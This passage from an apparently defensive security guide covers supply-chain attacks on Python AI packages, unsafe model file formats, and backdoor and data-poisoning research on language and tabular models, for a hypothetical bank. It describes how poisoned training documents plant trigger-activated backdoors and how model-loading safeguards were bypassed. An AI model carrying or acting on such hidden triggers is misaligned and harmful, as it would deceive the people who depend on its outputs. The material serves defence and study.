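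The number of victims is probably well below 49,000, because automated builds can download the same package many times a day. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release, but LiteLLM told anyone who had installed it on an internet-connected machine to assume that their credentials were stolen. An engine with restricted outbound connections and short-lived credentials would have been much better protected.

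### The attacks of March and November 2026

LiteLLM had already suffered a similar attack that year. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on 17 August that malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Four days later, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that stolen data had appeared online and mentioned a poisoned security scanner.

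The attack behind these August reports took place on 24 March. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a scanner that attackers had compromised on 19 March. Through Trivy they obtained a PyPI publishing token, which they used to release LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026), the malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the package, while 1.82.8 had a startup file that ran it without an import.

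PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes and the downloads at more than 119,000. It also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version automatically. That estimate is consistent with the download count, since LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in 152 minutes, and 119,000 is about 46% of that.

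Many of those users may not have known they had LiteLLM. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) found it in 36% of cloud environments. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* lists MLflow, the experiment tracker, among the projects that depend on it. A less authoritative source, CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*, counts 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM and says 88% of them allowed the malicious versions.

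Attackers also compromised the Python package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The package gets almost 200,000 downloads a month. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) reports that someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI on 17 November, 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30. They used startup files to steal credentials, mainly for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and sent them to a free web service that recorded at most 50 deliveries. The damage was therefore probably much smaller than in the LiteLLM attacks, although a single delivery could contain working keys to a company's cloud account.

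Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised releases on 25 November and told affected users to rebuild their environments and renew their credentials. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that Microsoft had closed the project's code repository as a precaution and given no date for reopening it. Wiz had not confirmed how the attacker got in.

### An admission procedure

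The procedure should cover every package and tool that runs on the engine or is used to build its software, including container images and security scanners. Most of the work happens once per package, and later versions can follow a shorter procedure.

#### Request

The requester gives the package's exact name and version, its purpose, and a link to the project's own website. The request should also list every dependency that would be installed with the package, because approving a charting tool with 40 dependencies means admitting 41 packages. The platform team first checks whether an approved package already does the job.

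#### Publisher and maintenance

The reviewer finds out who publishes the package, how many people maintain it and how quickly they have fixed past flaws. The reviewer also checks how releases reach PyPI. Under PyPI's Trusted Publishers scheme, a project's release system uses short-lived tokens instead of a permanent one, and users can check whether a version came through the usual route.

LiteLLM adopted this scheme after the March attack, in which the attackers used a stolen token. In October the attacker took over the release system itself, so checking the release route would have found nothing wrong. The scheme is still worth having because it makes simple token theft much less useful.

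#### Scanning and comparison

An ordinary vulnerability scanner looks up each package in a catalogue of known flaws, so it can't detect malware that appeared an hour ago. The bank therefore needs two further checks.

One way to test a package is to install it on an isolated machine with fake credentials, start Python, and record which files the package reads and which addresses it tries to contact. Reviewers should closely inspect any new startup file.

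The other check is to compare the package with the project's public source code. Singh did this for LiteLLM 1.107.0 and found an added line in a build file that did not appear in any public commit (a recorded change to the code). The release also did not match its version tag. Read noticed that Agent Framework's public repository had no release numbered 1.26.1 and that the source package that normally accompanies a wheel was missing.

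Someone has to interpret the differences, because some are harmless. Singh found five edited files in the LiteLLM release, but four of them contained a change that genuine releases also have.

Scanners need the same scrutiny as other packages and tools. Trivy's role in the March attack is a good reason to run them without access to publishing tokens, customer data or the bank's cloud accounts.

#### Internal mirror

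An internal mirror is the bank's own repository of approved packages, and the engine should install packages only from there. If the installer also searches PyPI, an outsider could publish a package there under the name of one of the bank's internal packages. The installer might then install the outsider's package because it has a higher version number.

Some mirrors fetch whatever package people request and keep a copy. Such a mirror would have delivered the malicious LiteLLM release and might have continued to after PyPI removed it. The bank's mirror should hold only versions someone has approved.

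#### Exact versions with hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every direct and indirect dependency, and the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

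Container images need the same treatment. During the October attack, the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected LiteLLM images, so a team that had locked its Python packages could still have pulled the malware in an image. Fetching images by their hash avoids this.

A hash shows that a file is the one the bank approved, but not that it is safe. A team that created its lock file at noon UTC on 21 October could have recorded the malware's hash in it.

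#### Component list

A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records every package in an environment, its version and hash, and which other package required it. The platform team should generate it automatically from what is installed, because a list updated by hand will soon miss indirect dependencies.

When news of a bad release breaks, the bank can use the list to find out in minutes whether any environment contains it, though the list itself doesn't block anything. If the bank also keeps the lists from past training runs, it can later work out which models a bad package may have affected.

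#### Updates and removal

The bank should update packages on a schedule, perhaps monthly, with a faster route for urgent fixes. Each update requires a new lock file, the automated checks and a trial run of the training code. Teams that never update avoid malicious new releases but accumulate known flaws, and eventually face a large, risky upgrade.

The platform team should remove packages from the mirror when no job has used them for about a year. It must remove a malicious version immediately, and should rebuild the affected environments instead of uninstalling the package, because uninstalling doesn't stop a background process that is already running. Cornelißen relays LiteLLM's warning that every Python start in an infected environment runs the malware again. Even checking the installed version can therefore do harm, so investigators should search for the malware's files without using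 Python.

### Which steps would have stopped the attacks

| Step | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | Agent Framework, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Only if the team didn't need it | Only if the team didn't need it | Only if the team didn't need it |
| Publisher and maintenance check | No, the project was genuine and active | No, and even the signature was genuine | No, the publisher was Microsoft |
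| Scan for known flaws | No | No | No |
| Comparison with public source | Probably | Yes, if someone followed up the differences | Yes, the release had no public counterpart |
| Mirror that fetches any version | No | No | No |
| Mirror with approved versions only | Yes, unless someone approved it that day | Yes, unless someone approved it that day | Yes, unless someone approved it that day |
| Exact versions with hashes | Yes, for teams that didn't update that day | Yes, for teams that didn't update that day | Yes, for teams that didn't update that day |
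| Component list | No, but it speeds up the response | No, but it speeds up the response | No, but it speeds up the response |
| Seven-day hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checks people tend to think of first, on the publisher's reputation and the package's known flaws, would have failed in all three cases. Each attacker exploited the reputation of an established project. Reputation checks are still useful against fake packages, which according to PyPI make up most of the malware published there.

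Locking package versions would have protected most teams most of the time, but every team has to update eventually. Holding new releases before admitting them protects teams that happen to update just after a compromised one is published.

### A seven-day hold on new releases

Under a seven-day hold, the mirror doesn't accept a version until it has been public for a week. The three attacks lasted about 2 hours 32 minutes, 1 hour 43 minutes and 55 minutes, so a one-day hold would have blocked them too. PyPI uses three days as its example. Seven days leaves more time for someone to discover a quieter attack. It inconveniences data scientists very little, because a version that came out last month is available immediately.

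The installers pip and uv can both apply a hold, but a user can override it with one setting, so the bank should enforce the hold on the mirror, where data scientists can't change it.

#### Security fixes

The serious drawback of waiting is that it delays security fixes. Attackers used to wait for a project to announce a flaw, but they can now use AI models to compare a new release with the previous one and identify what the developers fixed. LiteLLM (2026) assumes that "attack traffic, that previously followed advisories, now follows releases". If that is right, a bank that waits seven days before admitting a fix is vulnerable during the week when attacks are most likely.

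Flaws in open-source packages can be severe. *Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) describes a LiteLLM flaw that let anyone with a made-up token open a valid session, and confirms that it was exploitable on hundreds of internet-facing systems. A bank should not leave such a system unpatched for a week because of a rule that delays installing new releases.

Suppose the bank takes in 600 new versions a year, and 12 of them fix flaws that attackers could quickly exploit. Holding every version for seven days would add 7 days of exposure per flaw, or 84 days in total. A one-day fast route for those 12 versions would cut the total to 12 days, and the other 588 (98%) would still wait the full week.

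The fast route needs conditions, because an attacker can easily describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. A public security notice should name the flaw and the fixed version. The platform team should compare the new version with the old one and test it in isolation, and a second person should approve it. Smaller fixes are easier to check. LiteLLM released its critical fix of 27 October for four older series of versions as well, so users could take the fix without the other changes in the newest release.

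PyPI notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the hold for security updates by default, which the bank may not know. This default is sensible for many users, but a bank should still put these updates through the mirror and its checks.

The urgency of a fix also depends on who can reach the flaw. A flaw in a gateway that the whole bank uses may justify working through the night, but the fix can perhaps wait the full week if the same flaw is in a package that runs only inside isolated training jobs. The engine's owner can also restrict access to a vulnerable service, or switch it off, while the checks run.

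#### Fixes that suppliers release privately

LiteLLM finished the October fix on the 6th and gave it to paying customers through a private repository three weeks before making it public. It plans to make this early access permanent for fixes to the most severe flaws.

A hold is less useful for a private release. Fewer people use the release, so others are less likely to notice tampering during the week, and the bank may have no public source code to compare it with. Testing in isolation therefore matters more. The bank also has to receive the message. LiteLLM's private period was extended by a week because the company had trouble making sure that every customer knew about the fix and had installed it. A shared mailbox that somebody reads every day is a better contact address than the one belonging to the engineer who signed the contract.

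#### Malicious code that takes longer to find

A hold works only if somebody discovers the problem before the hold ends. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), the March malware was discovered because a bug in it started endless copies of the program and crashed machines. More careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer.

In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, about five weeks after the first infected release. A seven-day hold on new releases would have let it through. A six-week hold would have caught it but would make far more updates late, and an attacker can program malware to stay inactive for as long as they like. When malicious code is discovered after the hold ends, the bank has to rely on the limits it has placed on each job's access to contain the code, and on the component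 list to locate the package quickly.

Security companies examine new packages without waiting for victims to complain, so the common objection to holds, that nobody would discover the malware if everyone waited, is only partly true. PyPI works with security researchers, and reports from trusted ones can trigger an automatic quarantine.

### Abandoned packages

An abandoned package has no one to fix its flaws, and a stranger may be able to take it over. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies* gives the example of ctx, which an attacker hijacked in 2022 by registering the expired domain of its maintainer's email address. The owner of such a domain can receive the maintainer's password-reset messages. PyPI has required a second sign-in factor for publishing since the start of 2024, which makes this attack harder.

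Outsiders can't easily tell whether a package is abandoned. A small package that does one job may not need a release for three years, while a large one whose maintainers have ignored security reports for three months is already a concern. Estimates of how many packages are abandoned depend heavily on how the researcher defines "abandoned", so a bank will learn more by counting its own. If 9 of the loan-default team's 150 packages (6%) have had no release in two years, one person can look into all nine in an afternoon.

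The count of abandoned packages has to include indirect dependencies, which often go unmonitored. For each abandoned package, the bank can switch to an alternative, remove the feature that needs it, or copy the code and maintain it. Maintaining a copy is often more work than expected, because the bank has to find and fix the flaws itself.

### Package names that AI coding tools invent

Code written by a language model sometimes imports a package that doesn't exist, usually with a plausible name such as "credit-scoring-utils". Normally the installation fails, but an attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, publish malware under one of them, and wait for someone to follow the model's suggestion.

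The best-known measurements of how often language models invent package names come from *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), in which Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The invented names were also fairly predictable. When the researchers repeated a sample of the prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names came up every time.

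Those models are now at least two years old, so their rates are a poor guide to current coding agents, which can often look a package up before using it. However, if the bank's 40 data scientists each get 50 package suggestions a week from their agents, and only 0.1% of the names are invented, the bank will still see two invented names a week.

When a coding tool suggests a package, the person requesting it should find evidence for it from another source, such as a link from the documentation of a project the bank already trusts. Finding the name on PyPI is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it. PyPI gains around 700 to 800 new projects every day, so a new name attracts little attention. A seven-day hold doesn't help much either, since the attacker may have registered the name months earlier.

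The approved-only mirror gives the best protection, because an invented package name produces an error whether or not an attacker has registered it. The agent may then suggest another package or request approval for this one, but it shouldn't be able to approve its own request. The platform team should log these failed installations and check which of the names ever belonged to a real project. After a few months, the team will have measured how often the bank's coding tools invent package names.

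## Checking pretrained models and training data

The bank's approved-only mirror can hold downloaded models as well as packages, but models need different checks. A reviewer can read a package's code and compare it with the project's public source, but nobody can work out what a model does by reading the billions of numbers its file may contain.

Suppose the hypothetical bank wants to download a language model that reads applicants' payslips and passes their incomes to the loan-default model. As soon as a data scientist loads the file, it could run harmful code with all the permissions of that person's job. The model's parameters could also contain hidden behaviour, such as doubling the income whenever a certain phrase appears on a payslip. A scanner that searches files for harmful code can't find this behaviour, because it is stored as numbers, like the rest of the model.

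### Formats that can carry code

Pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, some of which import and call functions. A legitimate file uses these instructions to reassemble the model, but a malicious one can call a function that runs system commands. Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store numbers and labels in a fixed layout and have no instructions for calling functions.

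Pickle is still common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,023 popular repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

| Format | Contents | Can loading run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | Yes, by design |
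| TensorFlow SavedModel | Computation steps and parameters | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch file loaded with "weights_only" | Pickle, read by a restricted loader | The loader blocks most of it, but the model's code has to come from somewhere else |
| Keras (.keras) | JSON text describing the model, plus parameters | "Safe mode" restricts it, but has failed |
| Skops, for scikit-learn models | JSON text describing the model, plus parameters | The user approves unfamiliar items, but this check has failed |
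| ONNX | Parameters and a limited set of mathematical operations | Unlikely |
| XGBoost JSON | Decision trees | No executable code in the file |
| Safetensors, GGUF | Parameters in a fixed layout | Not by design |

If the bank's loan-default model uses boosted trees, XGBoost's JSON format is a good choice. The format omits some hyperparameters needed to resume training. XGBoost's documentation suggests pickle for teams that need them, but the bank can keep them in a separate text file instead.

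A file that stores only numbers needs a program to turn them into a working model. If that program comes from the same unknown source as the file, the bank is still running untrusted code and should review it like any other package.

### Loading protections that failed

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines five popular frameworks and five model-sharing sites. It also reports six flaws in Keras and Skops, which both advertised secure loading of complete models. Each flaw let a malicious file run any code on the user's machine.

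Researchers got Keras to run a system command while it loaded a model file, even in safe mode. Keras, like Skops, describes models in JSON, a text format that many people consider harmless. A Keras file lists the layers of a neural network by name, and Keras imported whatever each name referred to, so the researchers entered the name of a Python function that runs system commands.

| Software | How a file got past the protection | What the maintainers changed |
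|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | It named a system function as a layer | Version 3.9 imports only from trusted modules |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 and CVE-2025-8747 | It used Keras's own functions to switch off safe mode or download files | Keras now accepts only objects designed for saved models and blocks several internal functions |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | It used the older HDF5 format, for which Keras ignored safe mode without warning | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to HDF5 files |
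| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | It reached dangerous functions through a field that Skops did not check | Version 0.12.0 shows these functions to the user for approval |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | It showed the user a harmless name but called a different function | Version 0.12.0 checks the part of the name it used to ignore |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | It was not in Skops format, so the tool that writes model documentation silently used joblib | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's explicit permission |

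The attack through Keras's own functions bypassed the protection added in version 3.9. Google's security team initially declined to fix the HDF5 problem and told the researchers that it no longer treated safe mode as a security boundary, but the Keras maintainers fixed it. Google's team also wrote that "models are code", which is a sensible assumption for a bank to make.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe mode on, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small, but the bank's data scientists may well also trust a setting because of its name.

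### Scanners and false alerts

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their malicious files several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled two malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. It also labeled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a type of layer that can hold code.

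Even a very good scanner can produce mostly false alerts, because malicious files are rare. Suppose 5 of 10,000 files are malicious, and a scanner detects all 5 but also flags 1% of the 9,995 harmless files. It produces about 100 false alerts and 5 real ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 is real. If each alert takes an hour to investigate, one person needs three weeks for all of them.

Some scanners are much less precise. The table uses the same 10,000 files, the false-alarm rates that Qin and colleagues measured, and the same assumption that the scanner detects every malicious file.

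| Scanner | False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Weeks of work for one person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 0.7% | 70 | 1 in 15 | 2 |
| Example above | 1% | 100 | 1 in 21 | 3 |
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 420 | 1 in 85 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 25.4% | 2,539 | 1 in 509 | 73 |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 9,955 | 1 in 1,992 | 285 |

The rates for the three older scanners may not hold for typical files. Qin and colleagues mostly used files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, plus 21 that it had wrongly labelled unsafe. ModelScan's rate covers only the 70% or so of files that it could scan. None of the three could scan a set of seven malicious files packaged in unusual ways, so the bank should reject any file that its scanner can't read.

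DITTO, which Qin and colleagues developed, produces fewer false alerts because it uses a language model to assess what each file does with a suspicious function. It detected all 92 malicious models in their collection, but it might still miss a new kind of attack. By default it sends extracts from each file to an outside service, so a bank would probably want to run the language model itself.

A bank that admits 200 model files a year has a much smaller workload. At a 1% false-alarm rate it would get two false alerts a year and, if 5 in 10,000 files are malicious, about one real alert every ten years. One part-time reviewer and a deputy can handle that, but the reviewer may see only false alerts for years and start approving everything. The bank should therefore block a flagged file until a second person agrees to release it. Refusing pickle files whenever another format is available would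 also remove most of the alerts.

### Poisoning through outside data

Most research on hidden behaviour is about backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a phrase or a combination of values. Someone with access to the model file can add a backdoor by editing the parameters. An attacker can also poison the training data so that the developer's own training creates the backdoor.

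Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, so their contents can change after the publisher has checked them. An attacker can buy an expired address on the list and put new material there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, would cost about $60.

Attackers can also poison training data by posting comments on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without posting anything. About 3.4% of the web pages sampled had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to clean training data. Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance that a comment attempted on a random page ends up in a training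 dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated software.

#### How many documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

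Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and otherwise wrote normally, when their training data included 250 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

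Producing gibberish, however, is a very simple behaviour and causes little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

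Later work has partly answered the question about further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models by poisoning their initial training data. The backdoor survived when they then trained the models on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of requests containing an ordinary-looking trigger. Its scores on normal tasks were about the same as those of a clean model.

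This attack used far more poisoned documents, about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training data. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different, rarer trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. More complex behaviour therefore seems to need more poisoned documents.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, while Graf and colleagues, who taught models to prefer one company over another, found that later training removed more of that preference from larger models. The two teams tested different behaviours on fairly small models, so a bank cannot safely apply either result to the models it would use today. The bank should assume that a backdoor in a downloaded model could survive the bank's own additional training.

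### Poisoning through write access

The bank's own tables are probably the easier way to tamper with the loan-default model. Anyone who can write to them, or edit the preparation scripts, can influence the next model. A one-line edit that changes the definition of default from 90 days late to 120 could relabel thousands of loans.

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, describes attackers reversing the labels that show whether selected borrowers defaulted, so that a model approves risky loans or refuses good customers. It also cites an experiment on market prices in which changing 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

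Crude relabelling tends to make a model visibly worse, but backdoors may not. In image tests, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) measured backdoor success rates of at least 97%, while accuracy on normal images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

#### Evidence from loan, marketing and fraud tables

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) used several datasets, including one on loans. After they altered a very small share of the training rows, XGBoost gave the attacker's chosen answer almost every time the trigger appeared. In a stealthier version, the trigger was the most common value in each of three fields, a rare combination of ordinary-looking values. This version required altering up to 3% of the rows.

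The attack often worked without changing any labels, so a bank that reviews only label changes would miss it. On the loan data, the attack needed about twice as many poisoned rows when the labels were left unchanged.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) poisoned 1% of the rows in a bank's marketing data. XGBoost then gave the attacker's answer for about 94–95% of inputs with the trigger, while its normal accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. The attack also scored close to 100% on card-fraud data. That score is weaker evidence when the attacker wants fraud to look legitimate, because 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate and a model that approved everything would score 100%.

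One percent of the bank's 1.4 million training records is 14,000. An outsider would struggle to submit that many false loan applications, but someone with write access could alter the rows with one command. An attacker may need far fewer. In one of Pleiter and colleagues' tests, on forest data, 37 altered rows were enough to backdoor a neural network. For language models, the number of altered examples matters more than the percentage, but whether this is also true for loan tables is an open question.

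An attacker can target models like TabPFN without waiting for retraining. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes planting a backdoor in the labelled cases that such models use to make predictions, so the bank should protect those cases as strictly as the model file.

### The checks in order

#### Source

The reviewer identifies who published the model or dataset, which earlier model it came from, and what data the publisher used. A model adapted from another may have inherited a backdoor, so the reviewer should trace it back to the original model. The request should name an exact revision, because the publisher can replace the files in a repository later.

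#### Licence

Some licences forbid commercial use or require anyone who adapts the model to pass on the same terms. The bank should check that the licence allows its planned use before it starts technical tests. A publisher who can't explain why they have the right to share a dataset may also not know where the records came from.

#### Format

The bank should choose Safetensors, ONNX or XGBoost's JSON format where possible. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the requester should explain why no alternative will do, and the platform team should scan the file.

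#### Isolated loading

The platform team first loads the file on an isolated machine, as it does when testing a package. If the file is a pickle, the team converts it to a safer format there, and only the converted file leaves the machine. Conversion removes the code but copies the parameters exactly, including any backdoor. An uneventful test is only weak evidence that the original was harmless, since malicious code can be set to run only on a certain date or when it has a working connection.

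#### Known hashes

The team compares the downloaded file's hash with the publisher's, preferably using a hash listed on a different site from the download. It then records the approved file's hash, and the engine checks the file against it at every load. Datasets need the same checks, and a dataset that consists of web addresses needs a hash for the item at each address. As with packages, a matching hash doesn't show that the original was safe.

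#### Data-change review

Before each training run, someone outside the modelling team reviews what has changed in the data since the last quarter. The review should list every old record that someone has edited and compare default rates by broker, branch and product, because the overall rate can hide tampering. Suppose 56,000 of the 1.4 million loans (4%) defaulted, and an engineer relabels 500 of one brokerage's defaults as repaid. The overall default rate falls only to 3.96%. But if that brokerage arranged 5,000 loans and 600 of them defaulted, its own rate falls from 12% to 2%.

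The best check on a default label is to recalculate it from the payment records in the bank's main systems, which the modelling team can't edit. An image experiment supports keeping the check independent of the labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that changes 3% of the labels and none of the images. Searching for the wrong labels with a model trained on those labels gave an AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing. The same search with a public image model that had never seen the labels reached 0.967.

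Deleting the suspicious images removed the backdoor for only one of the four pairs of image classes tested. About a quarter of the attack survived for the other three. When the bank finds tampering, it should restore the whole table from a copy made before the tampering began.

Tighter permissions make the review easier. The training job needs only read access, and the account that loads new records should be able to add rows but not edit old ones. Each correction should be logged with the old value, the new value, the reason and the person who approved it. These limits matter more if the bank retrains automatically, because people might not check the data between runs.

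#### Behavioural tests

Validators should test the model on cases that never passed through the normal data feed. If the test records come from the same poisoned table as the training data, a model that has learned the backdoor will appear more accurate.

They can also search for triggers by changing a few fields at a time and looking for sudden jumps in the score. With 30 fields and 10 possible values for each, there are about 4 million ways to set three fields. Trying each one on 100 sample applicants takes about 400 million scores, which a fast tree model can probably produce within a day. There are about 594 billion ways to set six fields, which is too many to try.

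Methods for detecting traces of poisoning inside a model or its training data have a mixed record. Spectral Signatures, which flags training records that produce unusual activity inside a model, separated most of the poisoned rows in Pleiter and colleagues' tests. It mostly failed once they chose trigger values typical of the class they wanted the model to predict. Tajalli and colleagues evaded it in more than 78% of cases, and two other methods never detected their attack. The bank can still use such methods to find careless attackers.

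### What no current test can rule out

No current test can prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour. A validator can show that the triggers they tried had no effect, but the attacker may have chosen another one. Tajalli and colleagues' trigger shifts many fields at once, so the final values differ between applicants. A search for fixed combinations would therefore miss it.

Triggers can also depend on a prompt's meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model that gives politically slanted answers only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A validator would have to think of that combination to test it.

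Researchers are making progress on detecting backdoor triggers while a model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports almost perfect detection of inputs that activate backdoors in language models. However, the researchers already knew about these backdoors, so the results don't establish how well the method would work on a model from an unfamiliar source.

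The bank can reduce its dependence on these tests by making important decisions with models that people can inspect. A validator can read all three parameters of the small loan model, which are too few to hide a complicated trigger. The bank could also compare each income from the payslip reader with the salary payments into the applicant's account and send any difference above 10% to a loan officer. A backdoor that doubled someone's income would then lead to a manual check, even if every earlier test had missed it.

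## Keeping data inside secure environments

The checks so far apply to what enters the training engine, but data also leaves it, often without a break-in. For example, a data scientist may copy records outside the secure environment to finish a task and leave the copy there. That copy may have none of the hypothetical bank's usual protection, and the bank may not know it exists.

### How data leaves in ordinary work

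| Route | Typical case | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop extracts | A data scientist saves 50,000 loans in a spreadsheet to work on a train | Let staff view records remotely but not download them |
| Notebooks with saved output | The file keeps the first rows of the loan table under the code that displayed them | Clear the output automatically before anyone shares the notebook |
| Test systems | A developer copies live records to find a fault and leaves them there | Use coded or artificial records, apart from approved exceptions |
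| Storage links | An engineer sends a supplier a link that opens a whole folder and never expires | Block public links and make the rest read-only and short-lived |
| Personal cloud accounts | Someone wants faster processors | Provide enough approved capacity |
| Experiment logs | The tracker saves sample inputs with each run | Log totals and error codes instead of records |
| Suppliers | A consultancy keeps a dataset after its contract ends | Have suppliers work in the bank's own environment |
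| Prompts to outside AI assistants | Someone pastes an error message and 20 customer rows into a chatbot | Provide an approved assistant |

Notebooks are easy to overlook because people think of them as code. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, has a similar problem with GitHub. Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers have accidentally published participants' data with it. In its Oversight Committee's June report, UK Biobank (2026) concludes that the solution is to minimise the number of downloaded datasets, which leaves fewer local copies that researchers could publish by mistake.

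Employees use personal cloud accounts partly because many of them learned their skills on public clouds as students. Hub France IA notes that using such services can bring a company's data under foreign laws or put its intellectual property at risk. The group recommends teaching newcomers about these risks, encrypting data if the company needs a public cloud's processors, and requiring the IT security team's agreement for any tool outside the official catalogue.

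Staff training won't help much if a data scientist can personally rent a GPU in ten minutes but has to wait two weeks for one from the bank.

### Exposures through links, logins and public apps

In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had posted a link on GitHub to share some training material. The link gave access to their entire storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers and more than 30,000 internal messages. It also let visitors change and delete files, and it had been public for almost three years. Such links carry their own permissions, so anyone who has one can use it. Wiz warned that administrators had no central list of them.

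In a more recent case involving health data, an anonymous researcher warned the charity UK Biobank on 14 April 2026 that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Staff checked more than 160 listings. Most offered analysis services or public statistics, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those described data on all 500,000 participants. The charity believes nobody bought any of the data. The records had no names or addresses, but Computing's *UK Biobank data listed for sale in China in apparent breach* reports that they may have included sex, age, month and year of birth, and biological measurements.

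For two of the three listings, the lead researchers at the hospitals involved said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. The source of the third was still unclear in June. UK Biobank had limited means of checking these explanations.

The charity's research platform blocked downloads of the files it supplied but allowed researchers to download their own results. The people involved apparently modified tables of participants' data and exported them as results, and nobody checked what the exported files contained.

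It is unknown how long the data had been outside the platform. The charity's monitoring missed all the listings, and its independent adviser thought the charity might never have learned of them without the tip. Many older copies also exist, because researchers could download data to their own systems until 2024. About 700 institutions with expired agreements had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. Blocking downloads does not remove existing copies, so the bank should keep a register of every extract it allows, with an owner and a deletion date.

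The charity closed the platform on 23 April, affecting more than 28,000 researchers, and first expected to reopen it in early May. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported plans for a phased reopening, with closer checks on researchers' identities and on institutions' ability to manage data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a December event, indicates that the phased reopening is still under way.

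The case also shows the risk of relying on approval at the start of a project. Inoue (2026) argues in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight should continue after researchers get access, and that audit logs need to be tied to an institution's responsibility for what happens to the data later. At the bank, the head of retail credit data could approve each project's access and then review its exports every quarter.

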